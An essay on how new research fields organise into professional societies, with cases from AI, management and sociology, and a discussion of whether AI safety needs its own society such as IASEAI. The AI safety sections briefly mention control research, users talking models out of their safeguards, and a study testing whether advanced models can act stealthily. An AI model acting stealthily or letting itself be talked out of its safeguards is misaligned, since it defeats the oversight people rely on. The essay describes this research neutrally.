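# Professional societies for new research fields, and whether AI safety needs its own

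## Professional societies and the present state of AI safety

A professional society is a membership body for people who work in one field. It typically runs meetings and journals and elects officers from its members, and it may set rules of conduct for them. "Learned society" and "association" mean much the same thing. The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, is among the oldest. The Scholarly Kitchen (2015), a blog about academic publishing, gives an estimate of 25,000 scholarly societies worldwide.

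Researchers in a new field can found a professional society, become a section of an older and larger one, or continue without one, using workshops, journals and online forums that have no formal membership. AI safety, research aimed at preventing harm from AI systems, is now big enough for its researchers to face that choice.

### What a society does

For most members, a society is mainly a journal and an annual meeting. In a 2015 survey by the publisher Wiley, 72% of the society members who answered read their society's journal and 58% went to its annual meeting, according to The Scholarly Kitchen. The journal's editors and the reviewers they choose judge the papers, and over the years they set the standard for competent work in the field. According to the National Academies' *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005), a panel deciding on tenure (a permanent university post) wants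 to know where a candidate has published, but some of its members may never have heard of a new field's journals. This can put newcomers at a disadvantage. Prizes help to some extent, because the panel can recognise an award.

Members of a professional society usually elect its leaders. *Ten simple rules for forming a scientific professional society* (Gaëta, De Las Rivas and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard set of officers: a president, a secretary who keeps the records, a treasurer, and a few vice presidents who each handle one task, such as education or conferences. At the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the scientific society for AI, regular members vote in elections for the Executive Council and can become Fellows, an honour for senior researchers.

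Membership is fairly cheap. Lagisz, Bairos-Novak and colleagues (2025), in *Priced out of belonging?*, found a mean fee of about $68 a year for regular members and $27 for students across the 169 international societies in ecology and evolution that charged a fee and published it. At that rate, a thousand regular members bring in $68,000, which might pay for one employee. So most societies need other income, usually from conferences.

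Two further functions matter more in some fields than in others. A society can adopt a code of conduct and expel members who break it, though they can generally go on working. It can also make public statements in its members' name, which gives a request more weight than it would have from a few professors. According to the National Academies, nine American research societies with a combined 126,000 members once formed a Coalition for Bridging the Sciences to ask for a review of federal funding for the physics, mathematics, engineering and computer science on which biomedical research depends.

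### Why researchers join

Surveys of members find the same few reasons for joining a society, but rank them differently. In a poll of 340 readers of the magazine The Scientist, Grimwade, in *Why Do Scientists Join Societies?*, found that 67% gave meetings as an important reason, 66% the company of fellow scientists and 60% the journals. *The Metabolomics Society* reports that members of that much younger society, for metabolomics (the study of the small molecules in cells and body fluids), chose networking (65%) and the annual meeting (62%) as the most important benefits. By contrast, 66% of the 761 members in *Factors influencing pharmacists and pharmaceutical scientists' membership in professional organisations* named the organisation's mission as their main motive. Some of this variation probably comes from the different answers each survey offered, so the exact rankings are not very reliable.

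The Wiley survey of 2015 was far bigger, with nearly 14,000 respondents, and it distinguished reasons for joining from reasons for renewing. People joined for the quality of the journals, the prestige of the society, networking, or because they had to be members to attend a conference or gain a certificate. The most common reason for renewing was feeling connected to the community (41%), followed by value for money (24%). Wiley publishes journals and drew the sample from its own customer lists, which must bias the answers towards people who like journals.

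Non-members in the same Wiley survey most often cited cost as their reason for not joining (24%), but 15% said that nobody had invited them, and another 12% that joining had never occurred to them. Only 3% said they could get the same benefits elsewhere, yet 64% were satisfied or very satisfied with what they used in place of membership, such as conferences, colleagues and social media.

Careers have since become a more important reason for membership. *Careers Come First* (Roscoe, 2021), which reports a later Wiley survey, describes them as arguably the leading reason. It also reports that 15% of people who had left a society in the previous year did so for lack of career support. Age makes a large difference. In the metabolomics society, 36% of trainees valued the chance to apply for a travel award, compared with 6% of senior members.

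### The forms open to a new field

A separate society is one of seven forms a field can adopt. The table lists them roughly in order of how much commitment each requires.

| Form | Who decides | Who pays | Who belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal network | Whoever runs the mailing list or seminar | Hardly anyone; volunteers give time | Anyone who turns up |
| Workshop series | The organisers, with the host's consent | The host conference, sponsors or a grant | Speakers and attendees, for the day |
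| Section of an established association | Officers elected by the section, under the parent body | Section members and conference-goers | People who join the section |
| Free-standing conference | A board or steering committee | Attendees and sponsors | Attendees, for one year's meeting |
| Separate society | Officers elected by the members | Members, conference-goers, funders | Individual members |
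| Federation of societies | Representatives of the member societies | The member societies | Societies, and individuals through them |
| Licensing body | A board with legal powers | Licence holders | Everyone who practises |

The first two forms need almost no administration. Gaëta and colleagues write that a monthly seminar at a local university can get by with a mailing list and some cash for drinks and snacks. A workshop series needs a host and a programme, and is easy to stop because nobody has paid a subscription or holds an office.

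A section is a unit for one specialty inside a larger association. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, calls its sections special interest groups and keeps much of the control over starting one. Under ACM's *How to Start a Special Interest Group (SIG)*, proposers first send an outline covering the group's focus, its audience, its first activity, its overlap with existing groups and the volunteers who would lead it. A committee then either asks for a full proposal or tells the proposers to work inside an existing group for a while to gauge interest.

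Once a group exists, it has a good deal of freedom. According to ACM's *Structure and Functions of a Typical SIG*, members elect the group's officers, and an executive committee sets fees, gives awards and makes policy for the group's conferences. But the group faces a review of its viability, normally every four years, and disputes can go through a governing board to ACM's Council. Under the bylaws of SIGCHI, ACM's group for human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers), the group exists until the Council dissolves it.

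Other associations have made room for new fields in the same way. In December 2000 the American Academy of Microbiology held a colloquium on geobiology, the study of how living things and the solid Earth affect each other. The American Geophysical Union had formed a biogeosciences section that same year, and the Geological Society of America created a geobiology division in May 2001. The National Academies suggest that interdisciplinary groups inside a society can be a place to test new disciplines.

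Free-standing conferences are familiar in AI. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, belongs to a foundation with its own board, and people take part by registering for a given year. Its 2019 meeting had a budget of about $9 million, with $5.3 million from registration fees and $3.7 million from sponsors. By comparison, dues from a thousand ecologists came to $68,000. NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026* (2026) lists fifteen officers and board members, eight of whom work for companies, including three at Google DeepMind.

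A conference can also turn into a society. Hiroaki Kitano started an international conference on systems biology in 2000, and the International Society for Systems Biology grew out of it. A separate society needs bylaws, elections and usually a legal identity, since officers who handle money want protection from personal liability. The International Society for Computational Biology, for example, is a tax-exempt non-profit corporation in Delaware. Gaëta and colleagues are wary of membership fees, which take work to collect and put some people off joining. AAAI, founded in 1979, is an example of a long-established society. It holds conferences and symposia, publishes proceedings and a quarterly magazine, and says it aims to guide research planners and funders.

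A federation's members are societies. The American Institute of Physics is a federation, and students who join its Society of Physics Students get free membership in two of the federation's societies. The nine-society coalition was a looser kind of federation that existed for a single cause.

A licensing body differs from a professional society because membership is not voluntary. In Britain, the General Medical Council keeps the register of doctors under an Act of Parliament. Doctors pay it a yearly fee, and anyone it strikes off can no longer practise medicine legally. No society of researchers has that power over its members, and only a legislature can grant it.

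### What a shared paradigm is

Some fields make these decisions while their researchers still disagree about what good work is. These fields lack a shared paradigm, meaning agreement on their main problems, methods and examples of good work. The idea comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Geology has had a shared paradigm since the late 1960s in plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of slowly moving plates. Two geologists may argue about what drives a particular plate, but they accept the same seismic readings as evidence and learned from much the same textbook cases. Human-computer interaction has no such paradigm. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the field began with the quantitative methods of computer science and engineering, and later took in theories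 from cognitive science and from phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. Quantitative researchers still often sideline or misread the qualitative work that draws on these theories. One reviewer may admire a study based on ten long interviews, while another objects that it has no control group.

### AI safety today

How much the term "AI safety" should cover is itself in dispute, so any description of the field takes a side to some degree. On most accounts the technical core is AI alignment, which is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. Around it sit several other lines of technical work:

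- interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside a trained model;
- evaluations, which test what a system can do and how it behaves, especially where it might be dangerous;
- control, which aims to keep a system from doing damage even if its goals turn out to be wrong;
- robustness and security, including defences against users who try to talk a model out of its safeguards.

Some AI safety researchers work on law, policy and international agreements, which requires no access to a model. AI ethics, which deals with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI, is a neighbouring field with its own conferences, and many people work in both.

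Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers across the two fields. By main area, 32 worked on technical research, 26 on sociotechnical research (AI systems together with the people and institutions around them), 25 on governance and 10 on normative questions (what ought to be done). These proportions are weak evidence about the fields as a whole, because most of the sample came through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a membership body that incorporated in November 2024. A more reliable finding is that 77 of the 93 identified with more than one research area.

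*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review by Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety that appeared up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with human extinction. Most were about engineering problems and cybersecurity, and roughly two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete way of reducing some risk. The review is good evidence about the peer-reviewed literature of its time but weaker evidence about the field as a whole, since a lot of alignment research appears only as preprints, on company websites or on online forums. The Alignment Journal is an attempt to bring peer review to that literature. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed suspected the AI safety community of some prejudice on this point, in believing that much of the good research has come from outside traditional academia.

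Kasirzadeh and Gyevnar found peer-reviewed AI safety papers scattered across the large computer-science conferences, interdisciplinary journals and older safety-engineering outlets. AI ethics has more clearly defined venues in two conferences that carry the names of established associations, AAAI's on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and ACM's on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

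AI safety researchers work for four kinds of employer. The companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have safety teams. Non-profits include METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which works on control. Universities house groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments joined in late 2023, when Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes whose main job is to test advanced models. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) counted seven jurisdictions with similar bodies by October 2024. The British institute had a budget of £100 million until 2030 and the American one had $10 million for 2024–25. Neither had any power to regulate. They are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

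Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so every headcount is an estimate. In September 2025, organisations known for AI safety work had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, some 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The comparable figure for 2022 was about 400. The 2025 figure comes from listing every organisation found through a web search, 68 active technical ones and 45 others, and estimating from each one's website how many of its people work on safety. This method misses many Chinese groups, as well as researchers who do the same work in ordinary university departments or under another label. It also overcounts staff at some broad institutes where only some people work on AI risk.

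Safety staff at the AI companies are the hardest to count. The columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, to count them after the companies declined to provide any staff figures. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people in full-time safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The result appeared in March 2026 in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, among other places. Glass.ai included temporary fellows and people who hunt for security flaws in return for a bounty. Even so, three of the companies said its numbers were too low, and again declined to supply their own. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number of people who work on reducing risk.

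The two estimates are hard to reconcile. The September 2025 count lists 40 people at Anthropic, about a third of the number Glass.ai found six months later, and new hiring can explain only some of that gap. If Glass.ai's 373 replaces the roughly 105 people that the earlier count lists at the same companies, the total for the field rises to nearly 1,400.

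## How new fields choose between founding a society and joining one

Sociologists who study how research fields begin tend to compare them with social movements. A few people recruit others to a programme, need money and places to meet, and face an establishment that controls most of the jobs. The resulting theories are meant to explain why some fields last and others fade. They were not designed to explain why a field picks one form of organisation over another, so any conclusions drawn from them about societies and sections are partly inference.

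### Seeking admission

The theory closest to the question is by the management scholars Hambrick and Chen (2008). In *New academic fields as admittance-seeking social movements*, they examine the rise of strategic management, the study of how executives set a firm's direction and why some firms do better than others. They model a new academic community as a social movement seeking admission. Unlike some protest movements, it can rarely win by removing the people in charge, because professors in the older fields sit on the committees that hire and promote its members and review their papers. Hambrick and Chen divide the process into differentiation, mobilisation and legitimacy building, and offer propositions about each.

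To differentiate themselves, newcomers have to claim a subject by convincing others that the established fields neglect some important set of problems, or cannot solve them with their own tools. A more convincing claim improves the community's chances, but claiming a subject that a powerful field already covers will provoke resistance. A strategy scholar in the 1970s could point out, without taking a topic away from finance, marketing or production, that each of those fields had specialists while hardly anyone studied the firm as a whole.

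Mobilisation turns scattered individuals into a group that acts together. The propositions about it are that a community does better when outside conditions favour it (rising student numbers, vacant posts, new funding), when its members stand to gain from its success, and when they have built conferences, journals and networks to organise through.

Legitimacy building means getting established academics to take a new field seriously. Newcomers can do this by intellectual persuasion, showing that their results are sound and useful, and by emulation, adopting the methods and style of respected neighbouring fields. Emulation can conflict with differentiation, because a community that copies economics too closely will have trouble explaining why economists should not do the work themselves.

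In this model, a professional society and a section of a larger association are both part of the infrastructure for mobilisation. A section helps more with legitimacy, because its members present their work alongside the people whose approval they need. A separate society gives them more control over journals, prizes and programmes. The model therefore seems to favour joining a larger association first and adding a society later, while keeping the place inside the host. If a field withdraws completely, its journal may have no readers who can offer jobs.

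### Strategic management and its less fortunate neighbour

Strategic management followed roughly that path. It began as "business policy", a final-year course that American business schools taught mostly through case studies. The schools' accrediting body came to require the course, which guaranteed a supply of teaching posts. In the early 1970s the Academy of Management, the main association for management scholars, gave the subject a division. In 1977 Dan Schendel and Charles Hofer organised a conference in Pittsburgh that promoted the name "strategic management" and a more research-based programme. The *Strategic Management Journal* first appeared in 1980, and the Strategic Management Society held its first meeting the following year, in London.

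The division carried on and is now one of the Academy's largest. The society recruited executives and consultants as well as academics, and strategy scholars edited its journal. The division kept strategy scholars in regular contact with the rest of management research. Meanwhile, much of the field's work moved from case studies towards statistics and ideas from economics, the kind of emulation Hambrick and Chen describe.

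According to Hambrick and Chen, Social Issues in Management (SIM), another division of the same Academy that also dates from the early 1970s, tried to become an established field and failed. The division's *SIM 2025 Strategic Review Report* (2025) describes its scholars as sharing an interest in responsible behaviour by organisations and by the people in and around them.

A published reply identifies errors in Hambrick and Chen's assessment of SIM and also objects to their model. It argues that the model describes the "condensation and promulgation" of a field, meaning how a community gathers around a subject and promotes it, and cannot be used to test whether a field exists. For that test, the reply uses the sociologist Richard Whitley's definition of a field as a "reputational work organization", which is roughly a system in which researchers gain posts and resources by building a reputation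 with one another. The reply draws eleven features from Whitley's account, checks three candidates within SIM against them, and finds that none is technically a field. The candidates are corporate social responsibility, corporate political activity, and stakeholder theory, which holds that managers should consider employees, customers and others as well as shareholders.

This is a strange defence of SIM, because it depends partly on denying that SIM's main subjects were fields at all. But there is other evidence that "failure" is the wrong word. *The Sustainability and Popularity Paradoxes of SIM Scholarship* reports that SIM's core topics have spread throughout the Academy and that other divisions regularly deal with them, although SIM is not well connected with those divisions. SIM's founders succeeded if their aim was to get management scholars to study corporate responsibility, but they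 had much less success if it was to create a distinct field with its own recognised expertise. The popularity of their topics may have made creating such a field harder.

The comparison is also weaker evidence about organisational form than it first appears, because SIM scholars had a separate society too, the International Association for Business and Society, from 1990. Both communities combined a division with a society, so that arrangement cannot by itself explain why one prospered. The compulsory course and the jobs that came with it look like a better explanation.

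### Elites and outsiders

A broader theory comes from Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*. A movement in their sense is an organised effort to change how people in some area of research think or work, against the expectations of most of those already there. It is political because success would shift posts, attention and money from some people to others. It is also temporary: it breaks up, or it wins and becomes part of the establishment. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, sets out their four propositions, which in plainer words are these:

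1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are unhappy with the dominant tendencies of their day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as funding, jobs, prestige and rare equipment or data.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more access it has to places where its members can spend extended time with potential recruits.
4. Its success depends on presenting its ideas in ways that speak to the existing concerns of people in the field.

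The proposition about recruits should lower expectations of both societies and sections. An annual meeting lasts only a few days, while students spend years in a laboratory or doctoral programme, so a field with several of those may not suffer much without a membership body. But a large association makes it easier to present ideas to people who aren't yet convinced, because they are already there.

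The proposition about high-status researchers suggests that fields with well-known founders will tend to form separate societies, because those founders have prestige of their own and less need for a host society's. Frickel's book on genetic toxicology, the study of chemicals that damage genes, describes such a case. In 1969 a group of established geneticists set up the Environmental Mutagen Society because they were concerned that common chemicals might be causing mutations that people would pass on to their children. Its first president, Alexander Hollaender, had run the biology division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for two decades.

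In *Thinking Outside the Master's House*, Arthur disputes the emphasis on elites. She argues that many new disciplines come out of contentious collective action by political and intellectual outsiders, and gives women's studies and Asian American studies in the United States as examples. Students and activists pressed universities to offer both subjects in the late 1960s and 1970s. Both fields then got their own associations, the National Women's Studies Association in 1977 and the Association for Asian American Studies in 1979.

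Outsiders may organise separately because they object to the established disciplines themselves, a reason that Hambrick and Chen's model rather neglects. A historian who thinks that the history profession has ignored women may not want its leaders to choose the conference papers. Even so, founders of women's studies sought departments, degrees and permanent posts in universities, while keeping some distance from the older disciplinary associations.

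Arthur tested her argument on two cases, using secondary sources, and Frickel and Gross illustrated theirs with selected positive and negative cases. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel accepted that case studies do not produce general knowledge and asked for explicit comparisons between disciplines and countries. He also did not know whether some kinds of institution nurture movements better than others. For now, we can be fairly confident that both elites and outsiders found fields, but much less confident about which is more common.

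Some founders already belong to an established discipline and want to stay in it. Convert and Heilbron (2007), in *Where did the new economic sociology come from?*, traced 31 key authors in a specialty that took shape within American sociology in the 1980s. Nearly half had direct or indirect links to Harrison White, whose project began at Harvard. The 31 authors used quite different approaches, chiefly network analysis (the study of patterns of ties between people or firms) and neo-institutionalism (the study of how rules and conventions shape organisations). These groups had exchanged very little before they had a common label, but cited one another more widely afterwards. Convert and Heilbron think the specialty owed its relative unity more to agreement about what it was not, such as neo-Marxism or "socioeconomics", than to any shared intellectual approach.

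Economic sociology became a permanent section of the American Sociological Association in 2001. The association had good reasons to welcome it. The number of students majoring in sociology had fallen from 36,000 in 1974 to 12,000 in 1985, while economics was expanding and economists such as Gary Becker were writing about marriage and crime. People who wanted to apply sociology to markets were useful allies. Early funding from the Russell Sage Foundation also helped by giving the specialty standing with universities.

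### How AI came to have its own society

AI researchers had a section within ACM for thirteen years before they had their own society. According to ACM SIGAI's *History*, this special interest group, then called SIGART, started in 1966 and published a newsletter. From 1969 AI researchers also had the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which volunteers organized afresh every two years.

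At the 1973 conference, participants asked John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", to plan an international organisation of individual members. In a 1974 letter from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which he directed, he advised them to wait. He estimated that dues and conference surpluses would bring in about $10,000 a year (roughly $65,000 in today's money), which would not pay for even one employee. He saw no recent research that deserved a large prize, and he thought the worst outcome would be an organisation with several people "whose main activity was jockeying for power in it". The organisation could publish a bulletin, but encouraging people abroad to join SIGART seemed more reasonable to him.

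McCarthy thought a formal body would make sense if it became hard to find suitable people to run the conference, or if a dispute arose over who had the right to decide its future, with someone trying to pack the meeting. Such a dispute would require an executive committee that took its authority from a vote of the members. Until then, he preferred the arrangement that required the least total effort.

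Within five years the first condition had nearly been met. Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University was programme chairman of the 1977 conference and general chairman of the 1979 one in Tokyo. In *The Origins of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)*, Reddy (2005) recalls how much work fell to academics whose main job was teaching and research: reviewing papers, printing and transporting the proceedings, choosing sites, managing money and cajoling people into taking on tasks. He concluded that AI needed permanent administration and an institutional memory, which ACM and the engineers' society IEEE already had. In *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, Buchanan (2005) describes the same frustration with a conference that started up every two years and then shut down again, and with volunteers who could easily miss deadlines.

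On the way to Tokyo in the summer of 1979, Reddy met Bruce Buchanan, Don Walker and Woody Bledsoe in Menlo Park, California, to settle the details of the new society. Walker, IJCAI's longtime secretary-treasurer, agreed to do the same job for it. Allen Newell, a founder of the field and a Turing Award winner, became its first president. Reddy quotes him as writing that societies "pass from nothing to something by an act of social will". The founding council appointed itself, and almost all its members were Americans who had served on IJCAI committees.

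The founders took months to choose a name. "Artificial intelligence" was controversial among researchers and inflammatory to some people outside the field, including some computer scientists. According to Buchanan, the founders settled on it because they could agree on nothing better, and because the initials AAAI might gain some prestige from their similarity to AAAS, the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

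It is not clear why the founders did not build on SIGART. Reddy writes that AI could have become part of an existing society, but that getting one to accept it would have taken time and effort that he calls "too daunting". This is hard to take quite literally, since ACM had accepted an AI group in 1966. He was also writing 26 years after the decision to form a separate society, and had led that move himself. Perhaps the founders wanted an annual conference, a magazine and paid staff, and doubted that they could get these quickly from a body whose members had mixed feelings about AI. This is a guess, and Buchanan's recollections do not mention SIGART.

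The founders required each of the new society's activities to pay for itself. They set the fee for the first conference, at Stanford in 1980, at around $60, enough to break even. Membership fees were to cover the magazine and one or two support staff. In *Reflections on the First AAAI Conference*, Balzer (2005) says the meeting immediately became the leading AI conference in the United States. He attributes this to the growing field's need for an annual conference.

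In the early 1980s companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying rules. The first trade show had about 16 companies in one room at Stanford, and within a few years AAAI was filling Detroit's main conference venue. Surpluses, mostly from tutorials, built up an endowment of more than $5 million. McCarthy's arithmetic had been right for 1974, but McCarthy, who became AAAI's president in 1983, had not foreseen this growth.

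ACM kept its group but lost the chance to be the main society for American AI, along with the conference income. SIGART had about 3,800 members in 1980. Decades later, when its officers proposed changing the acronym, it had nearly 1,000, according to Gil, Das and Epstein in *From SIGART to SIGAI*. The chairs of ACM's other groups had agreed that "SIGART" did not readily bring AI to mind. AAAI probably contributed to the decline, but AI also went through a long slump during those decades, and newsletters became a weaker reason to join a society.

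The episode only partly fits Frickel and Gross's theory. The founders were an elite, with posts at places like Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. But their complaint was about administration rather than the leading ideas in AI, many of which were their own.

### When the host grows too large

Some specialties leave an association that has always accepted them. The International Behavioral Neuroscience Society, for researchers who study how the brain produces behaviour, began in San Antonio, Texas, in the early 1990s. Clemmitt's *Fledgling Neuroscience Society Provides Sharper Focus* attributes its founding largely to dissatisfaction with presenting work at the rapidly growing Society for Neuroscience. The new society's first president, Matthew Wayner, said that people disliked the size of the annual meeting and "all the simultaneous presentations".

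At a large society's conference, dozens of talks may run at once, so a researcher may miss the few that matter most and give their own to a room of strangers. Large societies can also drift away from small subdisciplines. But their size gives them political influence that benefits members, and researchers can join a smaller society without leaving the larger one.

The usual remedy is a section within the existing association. Ross (2021), in *Three cheers for divisions in learned societies*, argues that sections make newcomers feel less alienated, give junior members somewhere to publish and let people practise running things at low risk. Typically, he writes, like-minded members first hold their own panels, then start a newsletter or journal, and may eventually split from the host. A section can therefore keep a specialty inside an association or give it the officers and experience it needs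 to leave.

AAAI later helped to launch international conferences on particular areas of AI, and their success drew several of those areas away from its own national meeting.

### What pushes a field each way

A small field can rarely afford staff, which is the strongest practical reason for it to join a host society. But a large host makes a small field hard to find, which is a reason to leave. Whether a society can survive depends less on the number of researchers than on what they will pay for. In 1974, AI researchers had a biennial meeting that worked tolerably well, and a society would have offered them little else. By 1980, they wanted an annual conference badly enough to support one.

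Hostility from the host pushes a field out, though outright refusal seems less common than indifference or slow procedure. Mackworth recalls in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI* (2005) that the young field of AI established its paradigm by attacking and excluding rivals, including neural networks and probability theory. In 1987 neural-network researchers started a society and the conference that is now NeurIPS. Exclusion can also hurt the host, since neural networks later became the basis of most modern AI. A specialty has much less reason to leave a host that needs new members or subjects, as sociology did in the 1980s.

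The need for prestige usually favours joining an existing society. Junior researchers in an unfamiliar subject benefit from belonging to a section of a society that hiring committees already know. Famous founders can bring prestige to a new society, which may be why elite-led societies get going so quickly. But the founders' reputations rest on work in older fields and do not automatically pass to a student whose whole record is in the new one. For outsiders, an existing society's prestige may not be worth having if its leaders also decide which questions count as scholarship.

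A field's sources of income can favour either founding a society or joining one. Dues alone seldom support an organisation, so a field without other income benefits from using a host society's accountants and conference staff. Once a field's meetings make a profit, its members have a reason to want to control the surplus. A foundation grant can replace dues or meeting profits while it lasts. But it can also pay for seminars and books inside an established discipline, as it did in economic sociology, so foundation funding does not necessarily lead to a separate society.

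When a field needs to move quickly, the better route is usually the one with fewer people to persuade. Reddy and his colleagues settled their plans for AAAI in the summer of 1979 and held a national conference the next year, without submitting a proposal to anyone. Under ACM's present procedure, a new group may first have to spend time inside an existing one. But AAAI's founders had years of experience running IJCAI. A field whose members have never organised a large meeting might well get one sooner by asking an established association for a room and a place on its programme.

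## The case for a separate AI safety society

The founders of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) set up their own organisation instead of seeking a place on an established association's conference programme. IASEAI has since held two conferences in Paris. Its president, Stuart Russell, is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook on AI.

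Russell and his colleagues don't seem to have published a full argument that AI safety needs its own professional society, so the case for one rests partly on what they have built. The most detailed record of Russell's reasons is Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unofficial summary of a question-and-answer session he held for IASEAI on 29 January 2026. Its quotations and figures are second-hand, and at least one figure looks doubtful.

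### Whether safety can come first

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) exists to advance AI and also promotes its responsible use. ACM has a code of ethics for people who work in computing. But most members of both societies are paid to make computers do more, so an advocate of separation can reasonably expect safety to come second there.

In the January session, Russell criticized technology companies and their investors, and he does not appear to have made this complaint about AAAI or ACM. But his account of AI gives a reason for the complaint. He asked his audience to imagine an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers instead of building aircraft. The birds sometimes eat the passengers or drop them in the sea. When the regulator asks for safety standards, the breeders reply that they can't guarantee anything because they don't know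 how the birds work.

According to Russell, the developers of today's leading AI systems train very large networks and cannot work out what the result will do. He wants them to prove that a system is safe before they release it, as the makers of aircraft engines must. He says the companies answer that they don't know how to meet any requirement on risk, so governments should not impose one. Russell replies that nobody would accept this argument from the builders of a nuclear power station. He suspects that training a giant black box may be the wrong way to make AI for uses where people need guarantees.

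If he is right, safety researchers may have to tell other AI researchers to stop using their most successful method in some of its most valuable applications. A general society for AI researchers seems unlikely to take up that message. Safety researchers are also too few to outvote AAAI's other members. Even if they had their own section at ACM, ACM could close it.

This argument is strong for people who want to restrict AI development but much weaker for the rest of the field. Much safety research is ordinary engineering, and an AAAI member has no reason to resent a paper on making a self-driving car more reliable. The argument would also be more convincing if Russell or anyone else could point to a case where AAAI or ACM rejected safety work because it threatened progress.

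### A subject wider than computing

IASEAI's second conference covered subjects well beyond computer science. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference lists 58 items. One paper applies control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine within set limits, to the guardrails on generative AI. Another examines how the European Union's AI Act could build legal protection into the design of a system. Other papers present a proposal for an international agreement against creating superintelligence too early, a survey of the American public on how to govern AI, a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, and tests of how chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis.

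Some of this work crosses disciplines within a single project. Researchers at the German research centre DFKI presented a system called GRACE, which separates moral judgement from practical decisions. DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* explains that a "moral module" applies logical rules about which actions are permissible and learns those rules from a person's feedback. A second module looks for the most effective action within those limits, and a third checks that the AI agent keeps to them. The researchers used an AI therapy assistant as an example. Judging whether the design works would require some knowledge of moral philosophy and software engineering, and probably of therapy.

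Two of GRACE's designers, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski, also ran a workshop on human oversight with Markus Langer of the University of Freiburg and Johann Laux of Oxford. With the EU's AI rules in mind, they asked how oversight differs from other kinds of human involvement in an AI system and what makes oversight effective. Lawyers can explain what the rules require of a human overseer, but psychologists are needed to find out whether a bored overseer will notice a mistake. *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*, from the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, describes another session, where panellists presented an index of AI and human rights and another of AI and democratic values.

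Advocates of separation can say that no computing association covers this range. This is more true of membership than of conferences, since the AI ethics conferences AIES and FAccT have accepted work by lawyers, philosophers and policy researchers for years. But a lawyer can speak at FAccT every year and still have no good reason to join ACM, because its journals, prizes and elections are mostly about computing. So people outside computer science would probably gain the most from a separate society.

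The International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law (IAAIL) shows that a subject between two professions can support its own society without charging members. It has conferences, an academic journal, and workshops and awards for doctoral students. Anyone interested can join by emailing their name, location and organisation.

But AI and law is far narrower than AI safety. Someone who can review a paper on control theory will usually be a poor judge of one on European law, so a society that covers both needs two sets of reviewers, who may have little to say to each other. IASEAI also covers AI ethics, and one paper in its proceedings, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, is about the gap between safety and ethics research.

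### Independence from the companies

Russell makes the argument about independence most directly. In the January session he accused the big AI companies of publicly calling for AI regulation while their lobbyists worked to gut the European AI Act. He also blamed venture capitalists for turning American policy against regulation after the 2024 election. Before then, he said, politicians of both parties had taken the risks seriously. "We don't have 20 trillion dollars of capital behind us," he said of IASEAI, but he believes its positions are closer to what most people want, and that the public already favours caution but lacks an organised way to press for it.

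According to Stellar Moments, IASEAI accepts no corporate gifts, which sets it apart from many existing AI research organisations. NeurIPS, for example, takes sponsors' money and has many company employees on its board. IASEAI also differs from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM and others launched in 2016 to develop good practice in AI. Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists directors who work for Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and others from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation and several universities.

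Having company staff on a society's board doesn't prove that companies control it. A director from Meta can be outvoted, and may know things about deploying AI that no professor does. But a society that depends on companies for money has a reason to avoid positions they would strongly oppose, and may do so without being asked. Russell wants, among other things, to make AI companies legally liable for the harm their products cause. Campaigning for that would be awkward for a society that those companies help fund.

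IASEAI is more independent of AI companies in its funding than in its people. Its council includes Francesca Rossi of IBM, a former AAAI president, and Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Google DeepMind researchers published a paper in its proceedings on testing whether advanced models can act stealthily. Including company researchers seems sensible. If Glass.ai's count is about right, more than a quarter of full-time AI safety researchers work at four companies, and a society that excluded them would lose many of the people who know the most capable systems best.

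### From Bletchley to Paris

IASEAI grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation that has joined the association, progress towards cooperation between governments stalled after the summit, and in May 2024 a steering committee chaired by Russell met, aiming to create "a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI". The association became a non-profit corporation that November.

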